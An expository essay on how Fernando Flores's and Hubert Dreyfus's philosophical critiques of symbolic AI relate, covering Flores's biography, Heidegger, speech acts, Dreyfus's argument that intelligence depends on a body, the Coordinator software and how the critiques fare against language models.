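# How Fernando Flores's and Hubert Dreyfus's critiques of AI relate

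## How Flores came to study with Dreyfus and Searle

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) and Fernando Flores (born 1943) wrote two of the best-known philosophical critiques of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus, an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Flores, a Chilean engineer and former government minister, wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford. Both books start from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who held that people deal with the world practically before they think about it in a detached way. Dreyfus argued that intelligence depends on a body and its skills, while Flores and Winograd argued that language depends on the commitments speakers make to one another. Flores studied with Dreyfus at Berkeley, and they later wrote together.

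Both books attacked symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for handling them. A program of this kind might store "the cube is on the table" as a formula and apply rules of logic to work out what follows from it. The approach was a natural target because it turned an old philosophical view into engineering. Dreyfus traced that view to Descartes and summed it up as the idea that "all understanding consists in forming and using appropriate symbolic representations". Flores and Winograd called it the rationalistic tradition. Communications of the ACM later noted that when their book came out, the field had spent thirty years on expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement) and similar projects, with little success.

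Today's conversational systems run on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text rather than programmed with handwritten rules of grammar or inference. A critique could therefore be right about symbolic AI and still have little relevance to language models.

### From Santiago to Stanford

Flores went into politics before finishing a doctorate. Under Salvador Allende, the socialist who became Chile's president in 1970, he directed state-owned corporations and then served as minister of economics and minister of finance. He drew his theory of management in those years from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. He brought in the British consultant Stafford Beer to build Project Cybersyn, a computer network for steering the national economy in real time. Juha Himanka writes in *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista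 lähtökohdista*, a Finnish article on the philosophical starting points of programming, that the system was meant to track public satisfaction with the government as well as factory output. The system did at least help the government limit the effects of national strikes.

The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the government and the project, and the new regime held Flores prisoner for three years. According to Himanka, Flores had tried and failed to persuade Allende that Augusto Pinochet, whom Allende had put in command of the army, was dangerous. Flores later explained this in Heidegger's terms, as a case of being in the wrong mood. Himanka suggests that the episode may be why so much of Flores's later work aims at better communication. This is a guess, but it fits what Winograd said in a 1983 interview with Le Monde, *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot*. Winograd recalled that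 political life had made Flores very aware of the bond between language and action. Winograd said that he himself, as a mathematician, had thought of language more as a formal system.

As the guards relaxed, Flores's wife and friends smuggled books to his cell. strategy+business' *Fernando Flores wants to make you an offer*, a profile from 2009, lists what he read and reread:

- Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas, the German philosophers
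- Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, Chilean biologists who studied cognition as something living things do rather than as a picture of the world
- John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher of language

The profile has Flores reading Heidegger and Searle in prison, but doesn't claim that he discovered them there, as people sometimes assume. Himanka also reports that he read Heidegger and Maturana in prison, but doesn't mention him reading Searle there. There is some reason to doubt that Flores discovered Maturana in prison, since Maturana was one of the people smuggling in the books, according to strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), and Flores may well have already known him.

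Flores's own dating is more useful. According to Himanka, Flores has said that his thinking changed over four and a half years, covering his imprisonment and the eighteen months after it. Counting from the coup, that period ended in early 1978. By then he was living in California and talking to Winograd, so the change had begun but was not complete when he reached the Berkeley philosophers.

The San Francisco chapter of Amnesty International had adopted Flores as a prisoner of conscience, and the Chilean government would release him only if he had a job waiting abroad. Winograd told Vendelø in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002) that two Stanford professors, Bob Floyd and George Dantzig, created a research post for him in computer science with no specific duties. They funded it with grants for work close enough to what Flores had done before he entered government. Flores arrived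 in California in 1976. His degree was in civil engineering, and at first he spent little time in the computer science department.

### Winograd and the Berkeley lunches

Winograd did not know that Flores worked in his department. When Varela asked after Flores at a meeting, Winograd replied that there must be some mistake, since he went to all the faculty meetings and had never heard of him. Winograd looked Flores up when he got back to Stanford.

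At that point Winograd was one of symbolic AI's successes. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology he had written SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", and the program would reply that it assumed "it" meant the taller block. This was astonishing in 1970, but Dreyfus attacked SHRDLU for misrepresenting what understanding is, and pointed out that programs of the period could not follow simple children's stories. Winograd's next project, a language for representing knowledge in a computer, went badly, partly because computers were not powerful enough.

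The 2009 profile credits Winograd with introducing Flores to Searle and Dreyfus, but Flores already knew the philosophy. If the list of prison books is right, he had read Searle before he met him. Winograd remembered that Flores guided him in their first conversations, handing him a book on the philosophy of science and telling him to read it. They talked about it and decided to write a paper, which grew into a monograph and then into the 1986 book.

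Flores and Winograd began going to informal lunches at Berkeley led by Dreyfus and Searle. According to strategy+business, nobody there tried to convert anyone, but Winograd came away with a different idea of cognition. He later named his conversations with Dreyfus as an influence on his "complete shift of research direction" away from AI. Dreyfus's ideas could therefore reach *Understanding Computers and Cognition* through both Flores and Winograd, who wrote it together.

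### The doctorate

Flores kept the Stanford job only briefly. He wanted the doctorate that politics had interrupted. According to the 2009 profile, Dreyfus "pulled strings" to get him into Berkeley's graduate programme in interdisciplinary studies.

Who supervised him there is harder to establish. Reference works often list Flores among Dreyfus's doctoral students, but fuller accounts say that four people guided the work: Dreyfus, his brother Stuart (a Berkeley professor of operations research), Searle, and Ann Markussen. Winograd told Vendelø that he was also officially on the committee, "but it was never a question who was leading and who was following". Although he was formally an examiner, he worked with Flores as a collaborator. None of these accounts identifies who formally chaired the committee, but Flores did study with Dreyfus and Searle, and Dreyfus helped him get in.

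Flores's 1982 dissertation, *Management and Communication in the Office of the Future*, was about office work, which neither Dreyfus nor Searle usually wrote about. Flores foresaw large numbers of people communicating through computer networks while software coordinated what they did together. He was already interested in the subject before the dissertation. The Santiago Boys' bibliography *Fernando Flores* lists a 1980 paper with Juan Ludlow, "Doing and Speaking in the Office", whose title joins the two halves of his theme. The dissertation also resembles Cybersyn in part, but Cybersyn collected data for people to use in making decisions, whereas Flores had since come to think, as he told strategy+business, that "networks would be about communication, not just data".

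Flores's practical work began with his dissertation. He and Winograd founded a company, Action Technologies, to turn its central idea into a program, and in the mid-1980s the company released the Coordinator, which made users label a message as, for instance, a request or an offer. The two men were developing the theory in drafts of their 1986 book at the same time, which is one reason the book moves so freely between Heidegger and office automation.

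### A hammer, a chicken and a promise

Heidegger's best-known example, in *Being and Time* (1927), is a hammer. A carpenter putting up a shelf pays attention to the shelf rather than the hammer, which makes sense to her only together with nails, boards, and somebody who wants a place to put books. Heidegger calls this practical involvement with things and people, which comes before detached thought, *being-in-the-world*. If the head of the hammer works loose, the carpenter stops and looks at the hammer as an object with a wooden handle, a steel head and a certain weight. Flores and Winograd call this kind of interruption a *breakdown*.

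A symbolic program begins with the hammer as the carpenter sees it after the breakdown, as an object with a list of properties, and tries to build skilled use from that list. If Heidegger is right, this order is backwards, because the list comes second and makes sense only to someone who already knows her way around a workshop. Winograd and Flores make the same point about perception in general. When I describe myself as a subject looking at an object, I have already stepped back from the unreflective experience that came first. The University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus* says that Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger centred on the claim that knowing how comes before knowing that.

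The same thought applied to language leads to the *background*, the shared practices, skills and concerns that make a situation or a sentence intelligible and that nobody ever fully spells out. For example, "The chicken is ready to eat" means that lunch is cooked when said over a barbecue, but that the bird is hungry when said in a farmyard by someone holding a bucket of grain. Listeners rarely notice that the sentence has another meaning.

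One could try to give a computer a rule for this, such as that a chicken near a stove is food. But a family might keep a pet hen that wanders through the kitchen, so the rule needs an exception, and that exception needs others, because a family on a farm might cook the hen once it is old. Each exception requires more knowledge of how people live with animals and what they eat. SHRDLU could work out what "it" referred to because Winograd had supplied everything there was to know about its table of blocks. The 1986 book says this is impossible for the world outside the table: "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit."

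A defender of symbolic AI can answer that this only shows that the list is long. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the AI laboratory where Winograd wrote SHRDLU, held roughly this view. They expected a computer with enough memory and processing power to master many such small worlds. The chicken example alone does not refute them. Both critiques depend on Heidegger's stronger claim that the background consists largely of skills and concerns, which are not facts that someone could write down.

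The third idea came from a different school. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people often do something in saying something, as when a starter begins a race by shouting "Go!" His lectures were published in 1962, after his death. Searle, his former student, developed the idea into a systematic theory of *speech acts* such as requesting, promising and declaring.

Winograd used a promise to explain it to Le Monde. If I tell you "I will come tomorrow", I change the situation between us as well as predict my movements. In Searle's analysis, someone who makes a promise commits himself to a future act that the hearer would like him to perform, and his words count as taking on an obligation to do it. He ought also to intend to do it, but the promise binds him even if he doesn't, so a promise cannot be just a report of what is in his mind.

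Winograd added that a computer, not being a member of society, is not qualified to give its word. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, read the interview in translation and filled it with hostile notes. "Oh, what fun there will be in taking this book apart!" he wrote, three years before the book appeared. Beside the remark about promises, he objected that a computer might well be capable of keeping them. He then apologised, with some irony, and changed this to being capable of doing what it said it would do. The joke depends on whether keeping a promise involves anything more than that.

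Searle belonged to the analytic tradition and was not a Heideggerian. He reached his own notion of a background, a set of capacities that are not themselves representations, by asking what meaning depends on. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) explains the two men's fruitful years together partly by this idea, which Dreyfus saw as close to phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), and partly by their shared opposition to the hope that machines could match human intelligence.

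Dreyfus and Searle disagreed about what phenomenology can establish. Dreyfus held that a tennis player who returns a serve without thinking is responding to the situation, with no representation of a goal guiding her arm. Searle replied that her stroke still has conditions of success, set by her intention whether or not she is aware of them, and that a method limited to how things seem to the player will miss this. Flores could borrow from both without taking a side, because a promise binds the person who makes it whether Dreyfus or Searle is right about the tennis player.

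## Dreyfus's argument that intelligence depends on a body and its skills

Dreyfus (1972) began *What Computers Can't Do* by reviewing ten years of AI research, from 1957 to 1967. He kept finding a quick success on a small problem followed by a failure to extend it. Ross Quillian's program for storing the meanings of English words, for instance, held definitions of only fifty or sixty. Three years after Quillian finished it, Minsky admitted that nobody knew how it would cope with more. Minsky still expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Dreyfus argued that the setbacks did so little to shake this confidence because researchers relied on four assumptions, which they treated as axioms although each was only a hypothesis.

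### Four assumptions

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its on/off switches. Dreyfus considered this a question for neuroscience and thought the evidence had gone against it. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing bursts, but if the rate of firing carries the information, the brain is working with a continuous quantity, as a slide rule does. He added that even a digital brain would do little to support symbolic AI, because it might be a huge network of randomly connected neurons. A computer could simulate such a network, but the network would not be following a program of rules. Language models support this point, since they are also simulated networks, though not random ones.

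The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules, whether or not we notice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, tried to test this by comparing a program's steps with a person's own account of solving the same problem. After adjustments, the program matched one person's account with five exceptions. Dreyfus objected that they could dismiss the exceptions only by assuming that the mind works like a program, and that they then offered the program as evidence for that assumption. He also thought that people were confusing a description of a process with the process itself. For example, we can describe the planets' orbits with differential equations even though the planets don't solve equations as they move.

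The epistemological assumption is weaker and so harder to refute. It is the assumption that rules can describe any orderly behaviour, even if people don't follow them, and that a computer could use those rules to reproduce the behaviour. For example, a cyclist who shifts her weight to keep her balance winds along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Dreyfus accepted this formula as a description of what she achieves, but said it doesn't explain how she does it.

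Dreyfus thought language showed why the difference matters. A computer can use a grammar to identify well-formed sentences, but not to work out what a speaker means by one on a particular occasion. Rules for working that out would need further rules for recognising when they apply, and those rules would need rules as well. He took this regress from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. A computer could escape it only by starting from data that need no interpretation.

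The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts independent of one another and of any situation. Dreyfus thought this was the deepest of the four assumptions. Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and a million for great intelligence. Dreyfus replied that we can't even recognise a chair from a list of facts, because a chair makes sense only to someone who knows about tired legs and the custom of having furniture. McCarthy had proposed to treat "being at home" as a physical state. But someone can be at home while standing in the backyard, or stand inside a house they own without being at home because they haven't moved in yet.

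### The box in the pen

Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who had worked on machine translation. In the example, a little boy is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, because doing so takes knowledge of the world, and the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite.

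Minsky's answer was to tell the computer how big things are, so that it would know a toy box doesn't fit into a fountain pen. Dreyfus agreed that this works for the toy box, and he thought Bar-Hillel had been wrong to rest so much of his argument on the number of facts, since a computer can derive any number of facts from a few laws. But if someone whispers "The box was in the pen" in a James Bond film, the box may be a tiny device and the pen a fountain pen. The sizes of pens and playpens haven't changed, but they no longer determine which one is meant.

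So the program has to know whether it is dealing with a nursery or a spy film. A programmer might have it check what people are wearing and doing. But a scene has endless features, including the number of insects in the room, and the program can know to check the clothes and ignore the insects only if it already knows the broader context, that this is a social occasion. It needs clues to recognise a social occasion too, and it can pick those out only if it already knows that it is dealing with some human activity. The broadest context is human life as a whole, and there is no wider context from which to choose the clues for recognising that.

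The programmer could stop at a lower level by finding clues that mean the same thing in every situation, but Dreyfus said that nobody had found any. People also understand sentences that break the rules. "The idea is in the pen" is clear in a conversation about promising authors, though a rule about which things fit inside others would reject it because an idea has no size.

Dreyfus argued that people avoid the regress because they are always in some situation already, and they carry over expectations from the previous moment and adjust them. He considered whether a computer might start as a baby does, with fixed responses to nipples and smiles, and learn the rest. He couldn't see how fixed responses would turn into flexible ones, but he left the question open and said that nobody in AI was trying this approach.

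### What the body contributes

If people don't search through facts, something else must make the relevant ones stand out. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday and, for once, bets against the form. Nobody would have listed the effects of bereavement as facts about horse racing, because they bear on countless other things too. A computer could retrieve everything connected with the jockey, but it would then have to test each item for relevance, including the news that his second cousin has become a dogcatcher. The gambler notices whatever might go wrong without running such a test, because he wants to pick a winner and knows what it is to strain to win.

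This is Heidegger's picture of a world that human purposes have already arranged, as the carpenter's purposes arrange her hammer and nails. But Dreyfus found Heidegger too abstract, because Heidegger explained why things matter to people at all without explaining why any particular thing does. Dreyfus looked for that explanation in human needs and in the body. His account of the body relied on Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961), a French philosopher of perception.

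In his chapter on the body in *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus gives the example of reaching for a glass of water and getting milk. The first sip tastes of neither. You taste milk only once you expect milk, and then you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. The whole comes first and gives the details their meaning, whereas a program that recognises things from lists of features has to start with the details.

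Merleau-Ponty explained such expectations as ways in which the body is ready to act. To feel silk as silk, a person must have learned to move their hand in a certain way. We can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or just a look, without comparing a list of visual features with a list of tactile ones. The body keeps adjusting until it is coping well with an object, rather than checking the object against a specification. Merleau-Ponty called this *maximum grasp*. What counts as a good enough grasp depends on what the person is trying to do.

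Dreyfus argued that a programmer could not replace human needs with a list of goals for the computer, because we often don't know what we need until we get it. For example, a man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he sees his earlier life as having lacked her. No list written in advance could have included her, and meeting her changes what matters to him in everything else.

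Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, given components sufficiently like ours. But he claimed that a digital computer running the kind of program that AI researchers wrote could not be such an agent.

### From novice to expert

The 1972 book already has a short sketch of how people acquire skills. A learner follows rules slowly and awkwardly, until at some point the body takes over. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later turned this into a model with five stages, which they defended at length in *Mind Over Machine* (1986). Learning to drive a car with a manual gearbox shows how it works:

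1. A novice follows rules that anyone can apply without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses signs that only experience teaches, such as the sound of a labouring engine.
3. A competent driver notices too many such signs to deal with them all, so she chooses a goal that tells her which ones matter. She now feels responsible for how things turn out.
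4. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
5. An expert eases off without deciding anything.

Dreyfus called the expert's way of acting skilful coping. He argued that an expert no longer follows the rules she learned as a novice, even unconsciously and at speed, just as a child who has learned to ride a bicycle no longer uses training wheels. He and his brother Stuart used this to explain the limits of expert systems. An engineer who asks a specialist for her rules gets something like what she would tell a trainee, and a program built on those rules will be competent at best.

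The model relies heavily on how skill feels to skilled people, but an expert who reports that she isn't following rules may be unaware of them. Dreyfus answered that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that experts follow unconscious rules, because nobody had produced evidence for them. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether such rules exist.

### Papert's objections

Papert had already attacked the appeal to experience in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a furious reply to two of Dreyfus's earlier papers. He wrote that our impression of how our minds work doesn't show how a machine must work to get the same result. It reveals little even about our brains. For example, a clear blue sky looks continuous, though the retina is a mosaic of separate cells.

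Papert also accused Dreyfus of concluding that a problem was unsolvable whenever one method failed. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as if it could only check the items one by one. And he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. Papert pointed out with some relish that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of the papers was in press.

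These are good objections to the papers, but several don't apply to the 1972 book. Papert cited as typical the argument that people can respond to indefinitely many situations while a computer has only finitely many states. In the book, Dreyfus attributed this argument to Descartes and declined to rely on it, because a modern computer has so many states that the limit may never show. He also conceded that better techniques might one day let computers store and find vast numbers of facts. The regress of contexts doesn't depend on a computer's size or speed, since a faster computer would only go through the same regress faster. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, quote Newell, one of Dreyfus's main targets, as acknowledging that the published replies had never addressed this central objection.

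Papert's point about failed methods still holds. The regress is a problem for any program that identifies contexts by explicit rules, but it doesn't show that a computer can't identify them some other way.

### Neural networks and robots with bodies

Another approach already existed when Papert wrote. Frank Rosenblatt had built simple neural networks, called perceptrons, that learned to sort patterns from examples. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that single-layer networks have severe limits. They added that, in their intuitive judgement, adding more layers would be sterile, though they called this a matter for research. Rosenblatt lost his funding, and within a year or so hardly anyone in AI worked on neural networks. Papert had scolded Dreyfus for treating one method's failure as proof of impossibility, but he came close to making the same mistake about neural networks.

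When neural networks returned in the 1980s, the Dreyfus brothers welcomed them. A network adjusts the strengths of its connections until it gives the right outputs, without anyone supplying a theory of the subject. Geoffrey Hinton trained one on family relationships and found that a few of its units corresponded roughly to concepts such as generation or nationality, but most corresponded to nothing people have a word for. The brothers wrote that if such systems fulfilled their promise, they might show Heidegger was right that we act intelligently in the world without having a theory of it.

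The Dreyfus brothers doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits more than one pattern, so "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests have several defensible answers. People mostly agree on which answer is reasonable. A network might produce a different one, and if its designer rules out the strange answers in advance, the designer has supplied the good sense. The brothers concluded that a network that learned from its own experience to generalise as we do would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can be hurt.

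Dreyfus took the same position in 1992, when he reissued his book with a long new introduction as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. By then he regarded symbolic AI as a failure, and his argument about the body had changed. In 1972 he held that programmers could not write down what the body gives us, but by 1992 he held that a network could not learn it without a body of its own.

Some researchers tried giving computers bodies. Rodney Brooks at MIT built mobile robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored model of the world, and he said Dreyfus was right about the importance of the body. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, called this approach an important advance, but noted that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Brooks then joined an attempt to build a humanoid robot, Cog, which according to Dreyfus met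 none of its goals and ended up in a museum.

Philip Agre, also at MIT, drew directly on Heidegger. He and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Pengi responded to objects according to their role in the action, such as being a block close enough to kick, rather than their properties. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood something in Heidegger that he himself had missed. But Agre had decided in advance everything that could matter in the game, and Pengi learned nothing from playing.

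Dreyfus thought that an intelligent agent needed both a body and a way of learning in which past experience changes what it notices next, as a city looks different to someone who has learned her way around it. This requirement is reasonable, but it made his claim hard to test with robots, because whenever one failed, he could point to some part of human life that it lacked. Language models test the claim better because they have no body.

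### The argument after language models

Today's language models correctly interpret "The box was in the pen", including in the spy film if the passage sets the scene. Most of them turn each word into a long list of numbers and revise those numbers, layer by layer, in light of the words that came before. The mention of the boy and his toy box shifts the numbers for "pen" towards the meaning "playpen", without the program first having to identify the setting as a nursery. Dreyfus had observed that people work out the words and the situation together, and he thought that a digital computer must do one after the other. That was true of the programs he knew, but it isn't true of digital computers in general.

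The history of AI supports Dreyfus's case against explicit rules. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense, but the systems that finally handled ordinary language learned it from examples. This suggests that Dreyfus was right about where the difficulty lay, and earlier than almost anyone in the field, though it doesn't prove that no set of handwritten rules could have worked.

The claim that intelligence needs a body has held up much less well. In 1972 Dreyfus drew up a table of intelligent activities and the kinds of program that could perform them. He wrote "None" beside the group that included translating natural language and solving open-ended problems. Language models now do both. Dreyfus was mainly arguing about what computers would be able to do, and Papert read him that way too, so objecting that language models don't really understand what they translate would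 do little to defend his claim.

A better defence is that the models learned from people who have bodies. Their training text comes from writers who have been tired, frightened and in love, and whose use of words reflects it. A model can learn from them that a grieving jockey is a poor bet without having lost anyone. This would mean that intelligence depends on a body, but not necessarily the machine's own. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that there was no reason to think a world organized around human bodies and needs "should be accessible by any other means", but text has given models access to at least a large part of it.

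Dreyfus thought the outlook for a robot that played table tennis was "not very promising", because it would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived. Papert thought this was a routine engineering problem, and he was right. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the most advanced players. However, table tennis is a narrow task with one ball and a fixed table, so Dreyfus's complaint about Pengi could be made about this result too.

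The defence of language models also works less well for physical skills. A model can learn what people say about grief because they write about it so much. But hardly anyone writes down how hard to grip a wet glass, and if Dreyfus was right about skill, most people couldn't put it into words. A robot probably has to learn it by picking up glasses.

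## Flores and Winograd's argument that language depends on commitment

In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Flores and Winograd argued that being answerable for what you say is part of using language. A computer could therefore have perfect grammar and any number of facts and still not be a speaker. A robot that learned to handle wet glasses would answer much of Dreyfus's argument, but not theirs. If the robot told you it would bring you some water in five minutes and didn't, you could complain to the company that sold it, but it would be odd to tell the robot that it had let you down. Their case starts with a more technical point about what a program can represent.

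### Blindness

A programmer using symbolic AI has to decide in advance what kinds of things the program will handle. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) gives the example of a hospital computer that records each patient's diet as one item from a fixed list, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". Then the dieticians start limiting some patients' cholesterol as well, which modifies all the existing diets. The staff can add "diabetic low cholesterol" and "no-salt low cholesterol", but the list becomes unmanageable once some patients also need extra potassium. The hospital needs to treat a diet as a combination of separate restrictions, and the program can't devise that scheme itself.

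Flores and Winograd called this *blindness*, meaning that a description hides whatever its terms leave out. People's descriptions also leave things out, but people can notice when a description stops working. When the dieticians encounter a breakdown, they talk about it and draw a new distinction. A symbolic program can reason only about the objects and properties its programmer chose, however sophisticated its reasoning is.

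Flores and Winograd took part of this argument from Maturana, who had studied how frogs see. Some nerve fibres in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving spots, which helps the frog catch flies. What counts as an object for the frog depends on its own structure, which its history has shaped. Maturana concluded that animals don't build up an inner copy of a world already divided into objects. He saw language as a way for people to coordinate what they do, and rejected the idea that it carries information from one person to another.

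They also drew on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a student of Heidegger's who wrote about how we interpret texts. Gadamer held that readers always bring assumptions to a text and couldn't understand anything without them. But a text can conflict with those assumptions, and a good reader revises them. For Flores and Winograd, understanding someone therefore means being open to a dialogue that may change the terms you started with. A program that matches sentences to a fixed set of categories isn't open in this way.

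In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) was ready to defend the rationalistic tradition, but he admitted that some of the book's examples were a problem for earlier work in AI. His remedy was to develop non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information. This would help with the pet hen, since the program could stop concluding that she is food. It helps less with the diets, because the list divides things up badly but contains nothing false.

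### What a speaker takes on

In one of the book's examples, a woman asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and her friend says yes. When she can't find it, he explains that it is in the cells of the aubergine. His answer was true, but she was thirsty, and by saying yes he had led her to expect something to drink. Anyone who answers a question takes on some responsibility for whether the answer serves the asker's purpose.

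Searle had already sorted speech acts into five kinds: asserting, directing, committing, declaring and expressing. Promises belong to the third kind, but in Searle's scheme an assertion also commits the speaker to the truth of what she says. Flores and Winograd kept this scheme, but while Searle explained speech acts largely through the intentions of individual speakers, they followed Heidegger in thinking that meaning is social from the start. In their view, what a speaker has committed herself to depends on the practices she shares with her listeners.

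Winograd's examples illustrate the difference. "It's time for lunch" may be a remark or an order, depending on who says it to whom. If someone collecting money asks "Can you give me anything?", answering "a dollar" is a promise. An apology only counts as one if someone hears it. A manager doesn't ask her staff to come to work each morning, but if one of them stays home, everyone behaves as though she had asked, because she once told that person "You're hired".

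Flores and Winograd concluded that we treat one another as responsible beings as well as rational ones, and that a computer "can never enter into a commitment". It can only convey the commitments of the people who designed it. If a ticket machine has a sign saying that it gives change, the railway is making that promise, not the machine. In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) gives the more recent example of a ride-hailing app, which works by carrying the passenger's request ("pick me up") and the driver's promise in return ("driver arriving"). If the taxi drives itself, the company that runs it has to make the promise instead.

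The emphasis on commitment came largely from Flores. In his article, Winograd credits the theory of how requests and promises fit together to earlier papers by Flores, one of them with Ludlow, and says that without Flores's teaching "my perspectives would have been far different". The link to Maturana probably came through Flores too. The book's detailed account of how language programs fail must owe a lot to Winograd, who had written such programs. But nobody can say which of them came up with the idea of blindness. The book's focus "shifted dramatically" from draft to draft, and the two men did not try to divide the credit.

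### From a request to an accepted result

Promises usually come as part of a longer exchange. Flores and Winograd called the basic pattern a *conversation for action*, and they drew it as a diagram in which each speech act moves the conversation from one state to another. Suppose a nurse needs a painkiller for a patient:

1. The nurse asks the pharmacist for Tylenol by noon. The pharmacist can now promise it, decline, or make a counter-offer, and the nurse can still withdraw the request.
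2. The pharmacist makes a counter-offer of two o'clock.
3. The nurse accepts. The pharmacist has now made a commitment, and can no longer decline. She can only cancel, which means going back on her word.
4. The pharmacist sends up acetaminophen, the same drug without the brand name, and reports that she has done what the nurse asked.
5. The nurse says that this is fine, and the conversation is complete.

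At the last step, the nurse could instead say that the doctor had insisted on the brand. The conversation would return to where it stood after step 3, with the pharmacist still owing a delivery. The drug in the bag is the same either way, but whether it fulfils the promise depends on what the nurse and pharmacist understood by the request. If they understood it differently, they have to talk about it.

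The diagram covers only what people say, or what others take their silence to mean. It leaves out the pharmacist's thoughts and the act of fetching the drug. This made the diagram easy to turn into software, because a program can record who has promised what without needing any information about drugs.

### The Coordinator and its critics

The Coordinator, which Flores's company sold to offices, worked on this principle. It gave users a menu with choices such as "Request" and "Offer" instead of the blank message of an ordinary email program. A user who chose "Request" saw the prompt "What is your request?", followed by prompts for the dates by which the other person should reply and finish the job. The recipient got a menu of replies, including "Promise", "Counter-offer" and "Decline". Choosing "Promise" produced a message that began "I promise to do as you request", which many people sent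 without adding a word. After promising, the recipient no longer had "Decline" as an option.

The Coordinator never tried to interpret the messages. A request could be the single word "Noon?" if the two people often had lunch together. Consistent with the book, people did the understanding and the computer kept a list of their open promises. Flores had found in his training courses that people worked together better once they learned to distinguish different kinds of commitment.

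In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that the labels were a way of controlling people. She borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had asked why teenagers with fast cars called themselves "hotrodders". Adults had classed them as teenagers, and the new word gave them a category they themselves could police. Suchman asked why office workers' own ways of sorting what they say to each other weren't good enough for computer scientists.

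Suchman also argued that people work out what they mean as they talk, in response to each other. Someone who writes "Could you look at this sometime?" may be deliberately leaving open whether this is a request. The Coordinator made its users decide, and it kept a record that others could later hold against them. Suchman quoted an admission by Flores, Winograd and two colleagues that the program worked best where people were already confident of their position and power. She took this to mean that the program reproduced the existing order.

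Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, putting money in when he sold something and taking it out when he bought something. This worked until the business grew and he needed account books. A company with ten thousand employees can't function if each of them keeps accounts in a different way, and Winograd thought the same was true of keeping track of promises. He described the theory as a basis for building tools and denied that it was ever meant to capture everything about human conversation.

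But he conceded that the software had worked much better for handling engineering changes in a factory than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory, who were used to looser ways of working. He agreed that the people whose work a system represents have to help design it, and that it is dangerous to think any representation captures everything that matters to them.

The bookkeeping story shows that large organisations need some shared categories, but not who should choose them, which was Suchman's main concern. It even supports her a little, because account books are partly used to monitor people. Winograd mentions that his grandfather became more cautious once he had employees who might steal from him.

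The Coordinator also had its own blindness. In the theory, what an utterance commits someone to depends on how others take it, but in the program the sender picked a label from a list the designers had fixed, with a "Free-form" option for everything else. Suchman cites field studies in which people ignored the parts they didn't like. Both sides agreed that such software shapes how people live and work. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, made this a premise of her critique, and Flores and Winograd had written in their preface that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being".

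### Do language models escape the blindness?

Flores and Winograd knew that some programs could learn. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that judged positions by features such as the number of pieces on each side, and improved by adjusting the weight of each feature. They objected that this kind of learning happens inside a structure the programmer has fixed. The program can learn that one feature matters more than another. But if nobody has given it a feature for some pattern on the board, changing the weights won't enable it to detect that pattern.

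The reason behind this objection doesn't apply to language models, even though they also learn by adjusting weights in a structure that engineers have fixed. Samuel chose what his program's weights represented, but nobody chooses what a language model's weights represent. Its distinctions, such as the one between a playpen and a fountain pen, form during training. Flores and Winograd were right about programs like Samuel's, but they were wrong if they thought that adjusting weights could never produce distinctions the programmer hadn't thought of.

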